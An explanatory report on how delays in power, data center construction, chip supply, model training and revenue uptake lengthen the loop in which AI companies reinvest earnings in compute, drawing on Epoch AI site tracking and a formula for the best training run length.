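# How delays in building data centers and training models slow the reinvestment of AI revenue in computing power

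## What is the AI reinvestment loop, and where do delays enter it?

The AI reinvestment loop is the cycle in which companies earn money from AI models, spend it on computing power, and use that computing power to produce better models, which earn more money. Computing power, or compute, means the chips that train and run AI models and the work those chips can do in a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and spend much of what they earn, together with large sums from investors, on more compute. Each pass through the cycle takes time because companies have to make the chips, build the data centers, connect them to power, train the model and find customers for it.

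In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes the company's growth as this kind of loop (Friar, 2026). Friar reports that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to over $20 billion. (The industry often measures compute by the electricity it draws.) Compute and revenue grew at nearly the same rate, which is consistent with a loop but doesn't show whether added compute attracted customers or OpenAI added compute because it expected more customers. Revenue from 2025 also can't have paid for much of the compute that ran that year, since Friar writes that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance.

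Economists model the loop at two scales, the whole economy and the single AI company. In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), more capable AI raises output, which can mean a country's production or one company's revenue, and that output pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues think the company-level loop is clearly under way already. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, built its GATE model around the economy-wide loop, in which AI takes over human tasks and the extra production pays for the next round of investment. A separate loop, in which AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, can run without new data centers.

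Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% more compute makes a model 0.3% more capable, and that 1% more capability brings in 2% more revenue. The product is 0.6, so 1% more compute leads to 0.6% more revenue to spend. This calculation leaves out delays, so the result would be the same whether the revenue took a month or five years to arrive.

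### One dollar on its way round

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent about 15 cents of each dollar it earned in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and another 19 on partners' fees and marketing. At least 36 cents more went on compute for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. These estimates come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the company's filing for its planned sale of shares. The compute spending paid for machines that were already running. Whatever remained after salaries and other costs could go, along with investors' money, toward ordering new machines.

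After that order, a chip company makes and delivers the chips, contractors put up the building, and a utility connects the site to the grid or the owner installs generators. The owner records this spending as capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. An AI company may instead rent from a cloud provider, but then the provider has to build, so renting saves time only if the provider started earlier.

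Once the machines are running, the company trains a model on them. Training begins with pre-training, a long run on a large body of data. Post-training then shapes the model for use. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good results. After post-training, the company tests and releases the model, and customers start to pay.

| Stage | What has to happen | Order of magnitude | Belongs to |
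|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The company agrees terms and signs contracts | Weeks to months | Build lag |
| Chips | A supplier makes and delivers them | Months | Build lag |
| Building | Contractors put up the halls and the cooling | One to two years | Build lag |
| Power | A utility connects the site, or the owner installs generators | Years | Build lag |
| Training | The company runs pre-training and post-training | Months | Training lag |
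| Testing and release | Staff and outside testers check the model | Weeks to months | Training lag |
| First payments | Existing customers take up the new model | Days | Revenue lag |
| Wider use | Customers find more work for it | Months | Revenue lag |

The figures for chips and buildings follow Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which allows about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips and one to two years to build an ordinary large data center. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites queues of more than five years for a grid connection in some American regions, and notes that a large training run can take months of continuous operation. The other rows are rough estimates.

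Three lags make up the loop. The build lag is the time from the decision to buy compute to the day it starts running. The training lag is the time from running compute to a released model, and the revenue lag is the time from the model's release to the revenue it earns. Loop time is the length of one full pass, allowing for stages that overlap.

The revenue lag has no clear end point, because customers keep finding uses for a model long after they first pay for it. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. Extra messages bring in more revenue from businesses that pay by use, but not from subscribers on a flat monthly fee.

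Some new compute can earn revenue without a training lag. A company with more demand than it can serve can immediately use new chips to run a model it has already released. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve, according to Tom's Hardware. Using chips this way brings in money sooner, but the company is selling more of the same model, and a better one still has to be trained before it can be sold.

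Loop time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on AI systems that improve their successors, calls the time round a feedback loop the "generation time" and divides it by the number of doublings per pass to get the doubling time. A loop that takes two years and quadruples compute therefore has the same doubling time as one that takes a year and doubles it. Someone who sees only the growth curve can't tell the two loops apart.

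### Why the longest chain sets the total

Adding up the rows of the table would overstate the loop time, because several stages can run at the same time. At a hypothetical site, power might take 36 months, the building 18 and the chips 9. A company would wait 63 months for compute if it did these one after another, but only 36 if it started all three on the same day.

The site opens sooner only if the company speeds up the slowest step. If contractors finish the building in 12 months instead of 18, the site still opens in month 36, when power arrives, and the building stands idle six months longer. If the company instead finds a source of power that takes only 12 months, the site opens in month 18, when the building is ready. Opening it any earlier would then require faster construction.

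The company does better to apply for power at once, start the building in month 18 and order the chips in month 27, so that everything is ready in month 36. Chips ordered on day one would arrive in month 9 and sit in a warehouse for 27 months while newer chips came on the market. Ordering them later also delays most of the spending, since computing equipment is by far the biggest expense in a data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

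Companies don't always have chips, buildings and power ready at the same time. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. Microsoft lacked "shells", which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains as empty buildings with power and water already in place. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of power supply for AI data centers, notes that transformers and power lines take longer to build than the data center itself, and that some completed data centers can't yet connect to the grid.

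Other steps have to run in series. Training can't begin until the chips have power, testing can't finish until training ends, and customers can't use the model until its release. The loop time is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the one before it. If training and testing take 9 months at the hypothetical site, and revenue takes another 6 to build up, the loop time is 36 + 9 + 6 = 51 months. With the faster source of power, it falls to 18 + 9 + 6 = 33 months.

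Companies can partly break up that chain by opening a large site in phases and starting work in the first buildings while contractors finish the rest. They can also phase in power. Epoch AI describes a plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to run on local gas generators at first and connect to the grid later. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a developer who buys equipment judiciously could have a first off-grid phase within about 24 months. However, Epoch AI notes that developers may use the first buildings to find and fix problems before committing to later ones, in which case the phases run one after another.

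An owner may pay a good deal to shorten the longest delay. Newkirk and colleagues modeled several ways of powering data centers across the continental United States, adding the value of the compute lost while waiting to the energy cost of each. Solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network were rarely the cheapest source of energy, but they were the cheapest option in 85% of locations once the lost compute was included. That share fell to 55% when the model assumed faster delivery of gas plants, so the result depends heavily on the expected wait for each option.

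### Delay is different from throughput

Delay is the time between an order and its delivery, and throughput is the amount delivered in a given period. Throughput can be high even when the delay is long. If a factory takes a year to fill each order, a customer who has ordered a thousand chips a week for the past year now receives a thousand a week and has 52,000 still on order.

A company's pipeline is the compute it has ordered or is building but can't yet run. When orders are steady, the pipeline equals throughput multiplied by the build lag. A company that opens one gigawatt every quarter, with a build lag of three years, has 12 gigawatts in its pipeline. Outsiders see new capacity open every quarter, so the lag isn't apparent until the company changes its plans. If it decides today to double its rate of building, it will still open only one gigawatt a quarter for the next three years,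 and if demand collapses, the 12 gigawatts already in the pipeline will still be delivered.

Work on successive models also overlaps. While a company sells one model, it can train the next, and contractors can build the data center for the one after that. The company can therefore release models every few months even if each dollar of revenue takes years to complete the loop.

Delay and throughput affect each other once orders exceed what suppliers can make, because the wait for the same chip then depends on whether the capacity to make it exists yet. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, produced one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. A buyer who wants some tens of thousands can get them from existing production in about half a year. Larger orders may require new equipment in an existing chip factory, which takes about two years by Epoch AI's estimate, and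 orders in the tens or hundreds of millions may require new factories, which take four to five years.

Waiting lists for equipment and grid connections work similarly. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. Much of that time must be spent filling other customers' orders, since *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* gives 18 to 24 months for certain smaller models. Grid operators have traditionally served applicants in the order they applied, as *From Grid to Chip* explains, so a developer's wait depends partly on how many others applied first.

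### Investors can remove one of the waits

In practice, investors and lenders often pay for compute before customers do, although the loop described so far includes only customer revenue. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, about twice the annualized revenue of $6 billion that Friar gives for 2024, so revenue alone could not have covered it. OpenAI lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of infrastructure funding.

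This removes the wait for money from the loop, but not the wait for construction. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, yet Anthropic reports more demand than its compute can serve. It has presumably committed part of that cash, given how much capacity it has on order. Even so, it holds eight times its half-year revenue, so it is not short of compute because it is waiting for customers to pay. A company can spend more to get a better place in a queue or a faster source of power, but it still has to wait for data centers to be built and powered.

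Revenue matters even when outside investors fund the spending, because they invest in the expectation of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply cut their spending on scaling if the investments fail to bring in revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points to the same risk at Anthropic, whose customers can leave while its obligations to suppliers remain. Companies take on this risk when they order computing power ahead of demand.

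How much time investors remove from the loop depends on what evidence they need before they invest again. Epoch AI expects them to invest in stages, waiting for each new model to reach the market before they fund a much larger step. Each step would then include the full build, training and revenue lags, so longer lags would slow growth. Epoch AI concedes that investors might rely on earlier signs instead, such as better benchmark results. Friar describes an approach between these two, in which OpenAI commits capital in tranches in response to signs of demand.

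At the other extreme, investors trust a forecast. Each year, the company orders compute for the demand it expects three years later, without waiting for earlier sites to earn money. If the forecast holds, a three-year build lag delays the arrival of compute but doesn't slow its growth. Actual companies fall between these extremes, so the same build lag may slow one company's growth much more than another's.

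## How long does it take to turn an order into running computers?

The largest AI data centers have taken 8 to 16 months to go from land clearing to running their first chips, and 13 to 29 months to reach a gigawatt. These times come from observations of real sites, though a few of the dates are estimates. Published waits for power equipment are longer, up to seven years for a gas turbine, but many of them are what suppliers quote to new buyers. Other published dates are plans, which developers may not keep. How long a build takes depends largely on whether the company has to wait its turn for power or can find some that is available sooner.

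### Power

A developer that wants grid power first applies to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the new load, even on the hottest days or after a line fails, and list what the utility would have to add. The developer and the utility then sign an agreement, the utility builds the additions, and the site can switch on. Applications waiting for study and approval form the interconnection queue. If one applicant drops out, the list of additions changes, and engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it.

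Newkirk and colleagues take their figure of more than five years from several works, including two editions of *Queued Up*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory survey of power plants seeking to supply the grid. Data centers draw electricity from the grid instead, and Newkirk and colleagues warn that the process for connecting them may differ, but they consider the survey the best record available. Their model assigns each state the median time that power plants in its region took from first request to commercial operation between 2018 and 2023. These medians range from two and a half to five years, with about three in East Texas and Georgia. They are based on observed times, but those times include building the power plants.

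Electrical equipment also takes time to arrive. A data center connects to the high-voltage grid through a substation, whose transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Quartz (2026) reports average lead times of 128 weeks (about 29 months) for a large power transformer and 144 weeks (about 33 months) for a generator step-up unit, the transformer that raises a power plant's output to grid voltage. The figures come from POWER Magazine's analysis of data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. They are market averages, so a company that reserved a place in a factory's schedule years ago will wait less than a newcomer. If the site also needs new transmission lines, Quartz reports that planning, permitting and energizing them takes five to ten years, compared with 18 to 36 months for the data center itself.

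A developer can avoid much of this by choosing land that already has a connection. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the first two buildings could run from a 200-megawatt substation that dates from 2022, two years before contractors cleared the land, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, although the substation was also expanded in 2024. The campus's larger substation, which can carry a gigawatt, was unfinished when the first building opened in September 2025 but looked complete in satellite images from July 2026.

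Owners who can't wait for a grid connection usually burn natural gas on site, in turbines that drive generators. Newkirk and colleagues cite quoted waits of four to seven years for new turbines, drawn from two trade reports of May and June 2025, one in *Power Engineering* and one from S&P Global. Those quotes are now more than a year old.

In their own model, Newkirk and colleagues assume that a turbine arrives after 36 months, the fastest time a manufacturer had reported. They allow 40 months to build a simple gas plant, following the US Energy Information Administration. They assume that 30% of that work, or 12 months, must wait for the turbine, and that the rest can be done while the turbine is being made. The plant therefore takes 36 + 12 = 48 months. With the longer waits in the trade reports, the same calculation gives five to eight years.

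Turbine makers can't quickly clear this backlog. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that the three largest will supply about 100 gigawatts of generating capacity over five years, or 20 a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers in the United States alone will need a total of 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Utilities want turbines too. The makers have reason to be cautious about adding factories. They expanded in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to soar, and the collapse that followed nearly bankrupted them.

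Yet xAI, now SpaceXAI, connected gas turbines at its Colossus 2 site within eight months of clearing land. It put them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Companies can avoid the seven-year wait quoted for a large new turbine by renting turbines instead, and Quartz reports that some data centers use refurbished jet engines. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued building to eventually exhaust the supply of rental turbines and spare grid capacity.

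Solar panels with batteries take about 24 months in the same model, a planning figure that industry experts supported. The model's main example is a site of about 131 megawatts, and 24 months looks optimistic for a gigawatt. That much solar power could require 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers, according to Dwarkesh Podcast, although panels mounted at a fixed angle would need far less of both.

### Buildings

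Contractors clear and level the land, lay foundations, and put up the frame and roof. They then fit out the interior with power and cooling equipment, install racks of computers, connect the network and test everything together. On a large campus, each building goes through these steps on its own schedule.

Much of the public evidence on how long this takes comes from Epoch AI, which dates each step from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that free, low-resolution images show land clearing and new buildings. Sharper images, available less often, show cooling units and generators. For each site, Epoch AI looks for when land clearing or construction starts, when the site first shows signs of operating, and when the whole site can draw a gigawatt.

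Satellites can't show when computers start working inside a building. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building comes into operation 150 days after its roof is finished. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch uses the later date when it finds evidence of both.

The 150 days look short for New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs a campus for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the time from roof to first operation at more than seven months for Building 11, about six for Building 16 and about nine for Buildings 17 and 18. Most of these dates are inferred from how the buildings looked, so even the record of finished sites contains some guesswork.

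The record also understates the build lag because it starts when land is cleared. Before then, the company has to find a site, get permits, apply for power and place orders, and the lag includes the time these steps take.

Epoch AI reported that data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Many of those sites were unfinished, so the range includes planned times as well as actual ones. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation.

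The best-known fast project is Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, xAI reportedly built it in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. The company set it up in a disused factory, so it didn't have to put up a new shell. By September 2024 it was running with computing power equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, Epoch AI says. Newkirk and colleagues put the design load of a site with that many H100s at about 131 megawatts, roughly an eighth of a gigawatt.

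Colossus 2, also in Memphis, better shows how quickly a company in a hurry can build a full-size data center. Contractors began clearing land next to an existing building on February 28, 2025. The first 110,000 Nvidia processors were running by about October 19, less than eight months later. The chips and their servers could draw 490 megawatts by early April 2026 and 946 megawatts by mid-June.

Those last figures are for chip power, the capacity available to the computing hardware, which Epoch AI calls IT power. Whole-site power also includes cooling and other overhead, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts it 20–50% higher. When Epoch AI has no better information about a site, it multiplies chip power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). With the 1.4 multiplier, Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of whole-site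 power between early April and mid-June 2026, 13 to 15 months after land clearing.

The two large campuses on open land took longer. At New Carlisle, contractors started clearing land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running 16 months later. Whole-site power passed a gigawatt in March 2026, 25 months after clearing began, if the 1.2 multiplier is right. Abilene also took 16 months from land clearing to its first working building. It reached a gigawatt after about 29 months, if Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings is correct.

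Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives a shorter time for Abilene of 12 months for the first two buildings, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. But it measures from September 2024, when the developer Crusoe began vertical construction, to Crusoe's announcement that the buildings were operational. Epoch AI counts from land clearing, four months earlier, and thinks that only one of the two buildings was fully operational when Crusoe made the announcement. It estimates that the second followed in December.

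Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is unfinished, so its projected dates can't yet be checked against a result. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists the site as under construction in September 2026 and projects 1,632 megawatts of chip power in early 2028, which would be nearly two gigawatts for the whole site using the 1.2 multiplier. Quartz, citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that a first phase of two gigawatts will be complete by 2030. The two projections seem to describe about the same capacity, so published dates for one project can differ by as much as two years.

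### How many of the five gigawatt sites arrived in 2026?

In late 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that could become the first gigawatt AI data center, and it expected one to reach that size in early 2026. Quartz later reported, citing Epoch AI, that five sites of this size would come online in 2026. These forecasts should be judged by whole-site power, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses to track sites.

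The table compares the five candidates using the chip power that Epoch AI gave at the end of November 2026. The whole-site figures use Epoch AI's default multipliers, and the table shows a range where either multiplier could apply.

| Site | Chip power (megawatts) | Whole-site power, estimated (megawatts) | Past a gigawatt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | About 1,740 | Yes, on both measures |
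| New Carlisle | 1,037 | About 1,240 | Yes, on both measures |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | About 1,150 | Whole-site power only |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 810–950 | No |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 760–890 | No |

With a month of the year left, three of the five sites had reached a gigawatt of whole-site power, and two had reached a gigawatt of chip power. New Carlisle was the first to reach a gigawatt of whole-site power, in March, so Epoch AI was right to expect a gigawatt site early in the year.

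Some of these results are less certain than others. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but it gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* added them on November 1, a date Epoch AI had estimated from the progress of an earlier building. The estimate that New Carlisle passed a gigawatt of chip power in October relies on a rule of thumb for its newest buildings. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its chip-power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at close to a gigawatt could be above or below it.

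Prometheus, in Ohio, was one of the two that fell short, but it was still growing quickly. It had 471 megawatts of chip power at the start of October, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, which projects that it will pass a gigawatt on that measure in the third quarter of 2028. Meta has turned to large tents to add capacity there. It began five between April and June 2026, and satellite images already show all five standing. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that using tents halved the time to build compute, which was two to three years for the first five permanent buildings.

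Fairwater Atlanta, by contrast, showed no growth between July and November. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* already gave it 636 megawatts in July.

### Chips

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A manufacturer such as TSMC builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, which takes roughly three months for the most advanced designs. It then tests the wafer and cuts it into separate processors. Meanwhile, a memory company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy.

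Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a shared base with very fine wiring to make an accelerator. Assemblers then mount accelerators on boards, fit the boards into racks and ship the racks to the data center. Packaging, testing and assembly take perhaps two or three more months. These durations are rough, but they add up to about the half year that Epoch AI allows for an order of tens of thousands of chips.

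A gigawatt campus needs many more processors. Colossus 2 held about 440,000 Nvidia processors in June 2026, according to a company filing cited by Epoch AI. That is roughly 22% to 44% of the one to two million H100s that TSMC made in 2024, and each of the newer processors uses more silicon and memory than an H100. A buyer this large can't count on a supplier having enough spare output, so it has to reserve production in advance.

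The scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be finished. Suppose that in one month suppliers can make enough processors for 100,000 accelerators, enough memory for 80,000 and enough packaging for 90,000. They can finish only 80,000, and another processor factory wouldn't raise that number until memory production increased. Something like this has happened in China. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Chinese companies would ship fewer chips in the following year, mainly because they couldn't make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at home.

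Memory was probably also the scarcest part worldwide in late 2026. The South Korean company SK Hynix, a leading maker of HBM, has said the memory shortage will last through 2030. SK Hynix stands to gain from such a forecast, since customers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices, but the date is plausible given how long it takes to add capacity.

To make more chips, a manufacturer needs clean rooms and specialized tools. The most complex tools are lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. Tool makers have to fill earlier orders and wait for their own suppliers, which adds to the delay. If Epoch AI's figure of four to five years for a new chip factory holds for memory as well as processors, a factory approved in late 2026 would open between late 2030 and late 2031. Adding capacity within existing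 factories takes about two years, so it could bring some relief from about 2028.

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for three years of TSMC's investment in factories and equipment. Nvidia could afford to subsidize new capacity, but TSMC would still have to build the factories, install the tools and get the process working reliably.

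After delivery, installation takes weeks to months. Oracle started delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI considers three months enough to get about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors running in the first building. A new generation of chips can take longer, because engineers have to find and fix its early faults. A data center of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build, not counting any such debugging, according to Dwarkesh Podcast.

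### A worked timetable for one gigawatt

Contractors would finish a hypothetical campus with one gigawatt of whole-site power 34 months after the company decides to build it. Finding land, designing the campus and getting permits take an assumed 6 months. The first building opens 16 months after land clearing, as at New Carlisle and Abilene, so it is ready in month 22. The rest follow over 12 months, compared with about 9 at New Carlisle and 13 at Abilene. The company applies for power and orders transformers on the first day, and it reserves chips early enough for them to arrive as each building opens.

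The source of power then decides when the computers start:

| Source of power | Power available | First building runs | Full gigawatt runs | Last item to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines and transformers already secured | By month 22 | Month 22 | Month 34 | Buildings |
| Grid, in a three-year region | Month 36 | Month 36 | Month 36 | Grid connection |
| New gas plant | Month 48 | Month 48 | Month 48 | Turbines and the work that follows them |
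| Grid, in a five-year region | Month 60 | Month 60 | Month 60 | Grid connection |

If power is already secured, the build lag for the full campus is just under three years, and faster construction would shorten it. In the other three cases, the finishing date depends on when power becomes available, so faster construction wouldn't help.

The effect of a delay also depends on the source of power. If the chips arrive six months late, the campus with its own turbines opens its first building in month 28 instead of month 22. The campus waiting for a new gas plant loses no time, because its chips would still arrive long before the power.

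Companies have less time to spare when ordering transformers. If a company orders one with a 29-month lead time on the first day, the transformer arrives seven months before a three-year grid connection is ready. If the company waits a year, the transformer arrives in month 41 and delays the whole site by five months. Ordering early can therefore be worth the risk, even before the company knows exactly what it will build.

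A company that rents turbines until its grid connection arrives can start running its first buildings in month 22, even in a region where a connection takes five years. How much of the campus it can run in the meantime depends on how many turbines it can find.

### Late projects

Two of the five sites in the 2026 forecast were still short of a gigawatt at the end of November, and at least two of the other three reached that level behind schedule. Colossus 2 took 13 to 15 months, against a target of 12 reported by Quartz. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe planned to bring Abilene to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, which was about the end of May 2026, counting from land clearing. Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings is November.

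Four of the five projects missed at least one published date, although Colossus 2 was only a few months late and is still the fastest gigawatt site of the group. The sample is small and unusual. These companies have more money than most developers and better access to scarce equipment, so other projects may well run later.

Much of the visible waiting at these sites came after the buildings had roofs. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, but Oracle's announcement a month later implied that only the first two buildings were running. Buildings 5 to 8 all had roofs by late July, while work inside continued. At New Carlisle, five buildings still needed generators in February, and two more had roofs in June but unfinished cooling and generators. Power equipment, cooling and final testing seem to have delayed these buildings more than the shells did.

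Cleanview finds that OpenAI's Stargate sites are taking longer and costing more than those of its competitors. Stargate's developers are also building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generating capacity, more than any other AI company's partners. This exposes them to delays in turbine delivery and power plant construction that a site with a ready grid connection would avoid.

Some projects shrink or stop rather than running late. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, Texas, and Crusoe cut its plans for Goodnight, another Texas campus, from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* lists financing, equipment and local politics as risks for the remaining Stargate sites. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and a site in Michigan faces local opposition.

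The construction times leave out projects that fail early. Epoch AI adds a planned data center only after construction has started and only if the project has a significant chance of completion. A developer that gives up after four years in an interconnection queue never clears any land, so its wait doesn't lengthen the average.

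## How long does it take to turn running computers into a released model?

A leading AI company probably needs five to eight months to train and release a new model once a new cluster is running. This estimate allows three months for pre-training, one to three for post-training, and one or two for preparing the cluster, testing the model and releasing it. A company that only extends the training of an existing model can finish in a month or two. Leading companies publish few of these times, so some of the evidence comes from much smaller models.

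xAI's record offers a rough check. Its Colossus 1 cluster was running by September 2024, and in mid-February 2025, about five months later, xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained there. Epoch AI puts Grok 3's training run at 90 days, which leaves about two months for everything else.

### Preparing the cluster and pre-training the model

Engineers test a new cluster for bad chips, loose cables and software faults before training a large model on it, because a large run spreads one calculation over thousands of processors and a single failure can stop them all. No company seems to have published how long this testing takes. The closest figure is R&D World's report that xAI took 92 days to add a second 100,000 processors to Colossus, but that time includes installing them.

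Faults continue after training begins. Meta's engineers once couldn't keep a run going for more than a day or two on 128 machines, as Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues note in *The longest training run* (2022). Microsoft has since pre-trained its MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 of Nvidia's B200 processors in about 510 hours, or three weeks, and lost only about 40 of those hours to failures, restarts and repeated work.

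Researchers also train many small models to compare designs and data mixtures before they commit a whole cluster to one run. They can do this on older machines while contractors finish the new site, so the experiments needn't add to the training lag. No laboratory appears to have published how long these experiments take. In its estimate of spending by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI assumes that companies use a model's research compute several months before its release.

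Pre-training is better documented. Epoch AI's list of run lengths gives 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 89 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. More recent figures are for smaller models. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trained its open model Olmo 3 in about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days for a model trained on up to 512 older processors, plus 7 days for an intermediate stage on 64. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published run lengths for their 2026 models.

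### How long is it worth training one model?

A company could put more computing into a model by training it for several years, but by the time it finished, a rival that started later with better chips and methods might have overtaken it. Sevilla and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a formula.

They assume that a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips, starts training at time *S* and must finish by a deadline *T*. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*. By the deadline, each dollar has therefore bought this much computing:

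H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

Here H₀ is the speed a dollar buys at time zero. Waiting raises the first factor, because the chips are better, but lowers the second, because less time remains. Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best run length, T − S, is 1/g.

If a developer has ten months left, waiting another month to start training cuts its training time by a tenth, so waiting helps only if chips improve by more than about a tenth in that month.

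Sevilla and colleagues put hardware progress at 0.281 a year, which doubles the computing per dollar about every two and a half years. On its own, this rate gives a best length of 1/0.281, or about 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten the run, because a developer that starts later can use them to get more out of the same chips. Their rate of improvement adds to *g*, as does the growth of budgets. (A yearly multiple becomes a continuous rate when you take its natural logarithm, so 3x a year becomes 1.10.)

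| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate *g* | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, and algorithms by 1.7x a year | 0.822 | 15 months |
| Hardware, and algorithms by 3x a year | 1.38 | 9 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9 months |
| Hardware, budgets, and algorithms by 1.7x a year | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The 1.7x figure comes from older research on image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues suspected it was too low for language models. Epoch AI later used 3x. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the optimal training run further, and at 10x a year the formula would give less than five months.

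Growing budgets are a reason to wait only if the developer can't add chips during a run. If it can, it may as well start now and buy more as money comes in. But it may still be stuck with the algorithms it chose at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and got 10.2 months, assuming algorithms improve 1.7x a year. If they improve 3x a year, the same equation gives a little under seven months.

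The formula also implies that a run can be somewhat shorter than the optimal length without losing much efficiency. If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware progress is also counted, a six-month run gets about 94% as much out of each dollar as the best run, and a three-month run gets about two-thirds. A company whose cluster is already running may accept the loss of a third to release its model sooner or to free the machines for the next one.

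### Are runs getting longer?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the limit on the length of training runs was 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It also found that training runs had lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, based on 38 language models that were each among the five largest at release. On that trend, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

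The largest runs with published lengths stopped following this trend of 1.4x a year after 2023. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 15 days in 2020 and GPT-4 for 95 days. If runs had kept lengthening at the same rate, Grok 3 would have taken about six months. It took 90 days, although it used about 17 times as much computing as GPT-4. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days in 2025, but it used less than 1% as much computing as Grok 3.

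Leading companies may have lengthened their training runs since then without disclosing it. If the largest runs still took about 90 days in late 2026 and then started lengthening again by 1.4x a year, they would reach 8.6 months around the start of 2030.

Epoch AI estimated that longer training runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. As long as run lengths stay flat, companies need more or better chips to keep up the same growth. They then have to wait through the build lag again, whereas a longer run could use machines they already have.

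### Does the formula describe what developers do?

In 2023, students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, mentored by Epoch AI researchers, tested the formula against past training runs. They started with 746 runs and kept the 95 that had enough information. Most of the others had no recorded duration. The longest of the 95 runs took six months. That exceeded the tightest limit, which the students put at 5.4 months using newer estimates of algorithmic progress, but was within the looser limits.

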